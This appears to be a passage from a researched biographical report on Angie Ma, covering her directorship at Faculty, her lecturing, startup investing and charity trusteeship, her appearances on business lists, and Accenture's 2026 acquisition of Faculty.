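By January 2024, UKTN was describing Ma only as a co-founder. She spoke to Alejandro Cremades as a co-founder in DealMakers' *Angie Ma On Raising $60 Million To Build An AI Company* (2024), an episode released on 20 February 2024. "Co-founder" refers to her part in starting the company in 2014 and carries no duties. Entrepreneur UK wrote in 2025 of Faculty "under Ma's leadership", which is misleading because Warner was chief executive and Ma no longer had an executive title.

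She still had a formal role as a board member. The Companies House register entry under her full name, *Se Miao Angie MA*, shows that she had been a director of Faculty Science Limited, the company's legal name, since its incorporation. She also became a director of the related nominee company on 6 November 2019.

Endole's *Faculty Science Limited*, which republishes register data, still listed her in January 2026 as one of five directors, alongside Warner, Brookes, Saul Klein of LocalGlobe and Mark Beith, a growth equity investor. (The register entry under Brookes's name therefore omits his seat on the main board.) Directors oversee a company's executives and share legal responsibility for how it is run, so Ma would have kept a say in Faculty's major decisions.

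### Lectures, startups and a cancer charity

Faculty says that Ma lectures to graduate students at Imperial and UCL, but not what she teaches or how often. This statement was on its site in November 2025 and is still there a year later, so it may be out of date.

Ma also invests in and mentors startups. London Tech Week lists their fields as science, technology and skills development, while SheCanCode lists education instead of skills. Neither source names the startups or gives their number or the amount she has invested. In April 2024, Companies House listed only three directorships for her, two at Faculty companies and one at a charity, so she does not seem to have sat on the board of any startup she backed, which is common for people who invest small sums in new companies.

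Her public advice to founders gives some idea of what she might tell them in private. When Alejandro Cremades asked what advice she would give her younger self before starting a business, she said to think hard first, because it is "really tough" and the odds of success are not very high. She also recommended working towards a "less wrong model of the world". She said that everyone's understanding is biased, and that founders in a new field need a more accurate picture to make good decisions because they are doing things very few people have done before.

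The phrase may allude to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning whose members have long discussed the dangers of AI. That would fit her story of joining a community concerned with AI safety, but she may not have intended the allusion.

Ma became a trustee of the charity Target Ovarian Cancer on 29 February 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees TARGET OVARIAN CANCER*, and was one of eight trustees that July. Trustees are responsible for controlling a charity's work and management. A director at Bupa Health Clinics and the director of research at WhatsApp joined the board on the same day as Ma.

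Ma's biography on Target Ovarian Cancer's *Our trustees* describes her experience of using technology in organisations, which is probably why the charity wanted her. Several other trustees mention relatives or friends who died of cancer. Earlier diagnosis is one of the charity's main concerns, but the biography does not mention Ma's past research on instruments for medical diagnosis. Endole still linked her to the charity in January 2026. London Tech Week calls her an adviser and trustee for "various charities", but the registers confirm only her trusteeship at Target Ovarian Cancer.

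### Lists and profiles

Ma has appeared on lists of notable people in technology and business, but none of these listings is a prize for her own work. Her entry on the Asians in Tech site is a short biography, with no ranking or explanation of why the site chose her. It calls the company ASI, so it dates from before February 2019.

*Inspiring women*, a journalistic profile, describes the business and its funding, and has a section on how Ma won over investors. The £1.5m it mentions was the 2016 round, which Ma raised with Warner and Brookes.

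The E2E Female 100 for 2025 has clearer criteria. E2E, a network for founders, executives and investors, publishes it in association with The Independent. The Independent's *E2E Female 100 list for 2025 revealed* (2025) describes it as an index of the 100 fastest-growing British businesses led or founded by women. E2E compiled it from company data with help from the credit-checking firms Creditsafe and Experian. The announcement lists Ma but does not give Faculty's position or specify whether growth was measured by revenue, profit or staff numbers.

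Faculty's place on the list is therefore stronger evidence of the company's growth than of Ma's performance. A business with one woman among three founders can qualify, and Ma had no executive job for most of the roughly three years of growth in question. She still deserves some of the credit because she had already helped build the company. The Independent, which helps run the list, promoted it with *Dr. Angie Ma on AI, leadership, and making the E2E 100 list*, a video of less than 90 seconds that calls her inclusion both a personal milestone and a sign of women's impact in AI.

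ASI Data Science was also honoured as a company, placing 39th in the 2017 Startups 100, a ranking of young British businesses. In the entry, Donnelly praises all three founders and the Fellowship.

### The sale to Accenture

Accenture, a consulting and technology company with about 784,000 employees, agreed on 6 January 2026 to buy Faculty (Faculty, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) presents the deal as part of Accenture's effort to recast itself as a leader in AI. The sale closed on 16 March. More than 400 Faculty staff moved to Accenture, and Warner became Accenture's chief technology officer and joined its global management committee (Accenture, 2026).

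Accenture, one of the world's largest consultancies, also acquired the Fellowship and Frontier, the software behind the Welsh discharge planner. The Fellowship, Ma's programme, was Faculty's entire business when it started as a small company.

The companies did not disclose the price. Consultancy.uk's *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026) cites a Financial Times report in which two Faculty investors, Apax Digital and Mercuri, said the deal made the company a "unicorn", a startup worth more than $1 billion (about £740m). Investors like to report a high valuation because it reflects well on them, but these two were also in a position to know the terms.

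At that value, Accenture paid at least seventeen times Faculty's revenue of £41.7m for the year to March 2025. Revenue had risen by 29%, but the company made a pre-tax loss of £3.8m. According to Endole, its cash fell by about £5m over the year to £12m. At that rate, the remaining cash would last a little over two years. Accenture was evidently paying for the staff, the software and the prospect of growth.

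Nobody has reported how much Ma received from the sale, and it can't be reliably estimated without knowing her actual shareholding and the final price. Endole counted 55 shareholders shortly before the sale. Ma had probably held no more than a quarter of the shares since November 2019, and the Apax investment in 2021 likely reduced her stake further.

### Ma's position since the sale

Accenture does not mention Ma in its announcement of the completed sale. She may be among the 400 people who moved, or she may have sold her shares and left.

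Faculty's leadership page still listed Ma as a co-founder in November 2026. It also listed Warner as chief executive, which looks out of date but may be correct, because Accenture said he was expanding his role to "also become" its technology chief. The page seems to have changed since the 2025 version, adding the chief financial officer and dropping a product executive. Ma remained on it with the same biography, but the changes may have been made before the sale.

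Even if the page is current, it does not show that Ma works at Faculty, since she will always be a co-founder. London Tech Week used the same title in March 2026, but its biography is undated and may also be older than the sale. The latest available evidence of a formal position is her directorship in January 2026, two months before Accenture took over. New owners often replace a company's directors, so she may not have kept it. Her present role, if she has one at Faculty or Accenture, is not publicly documented.
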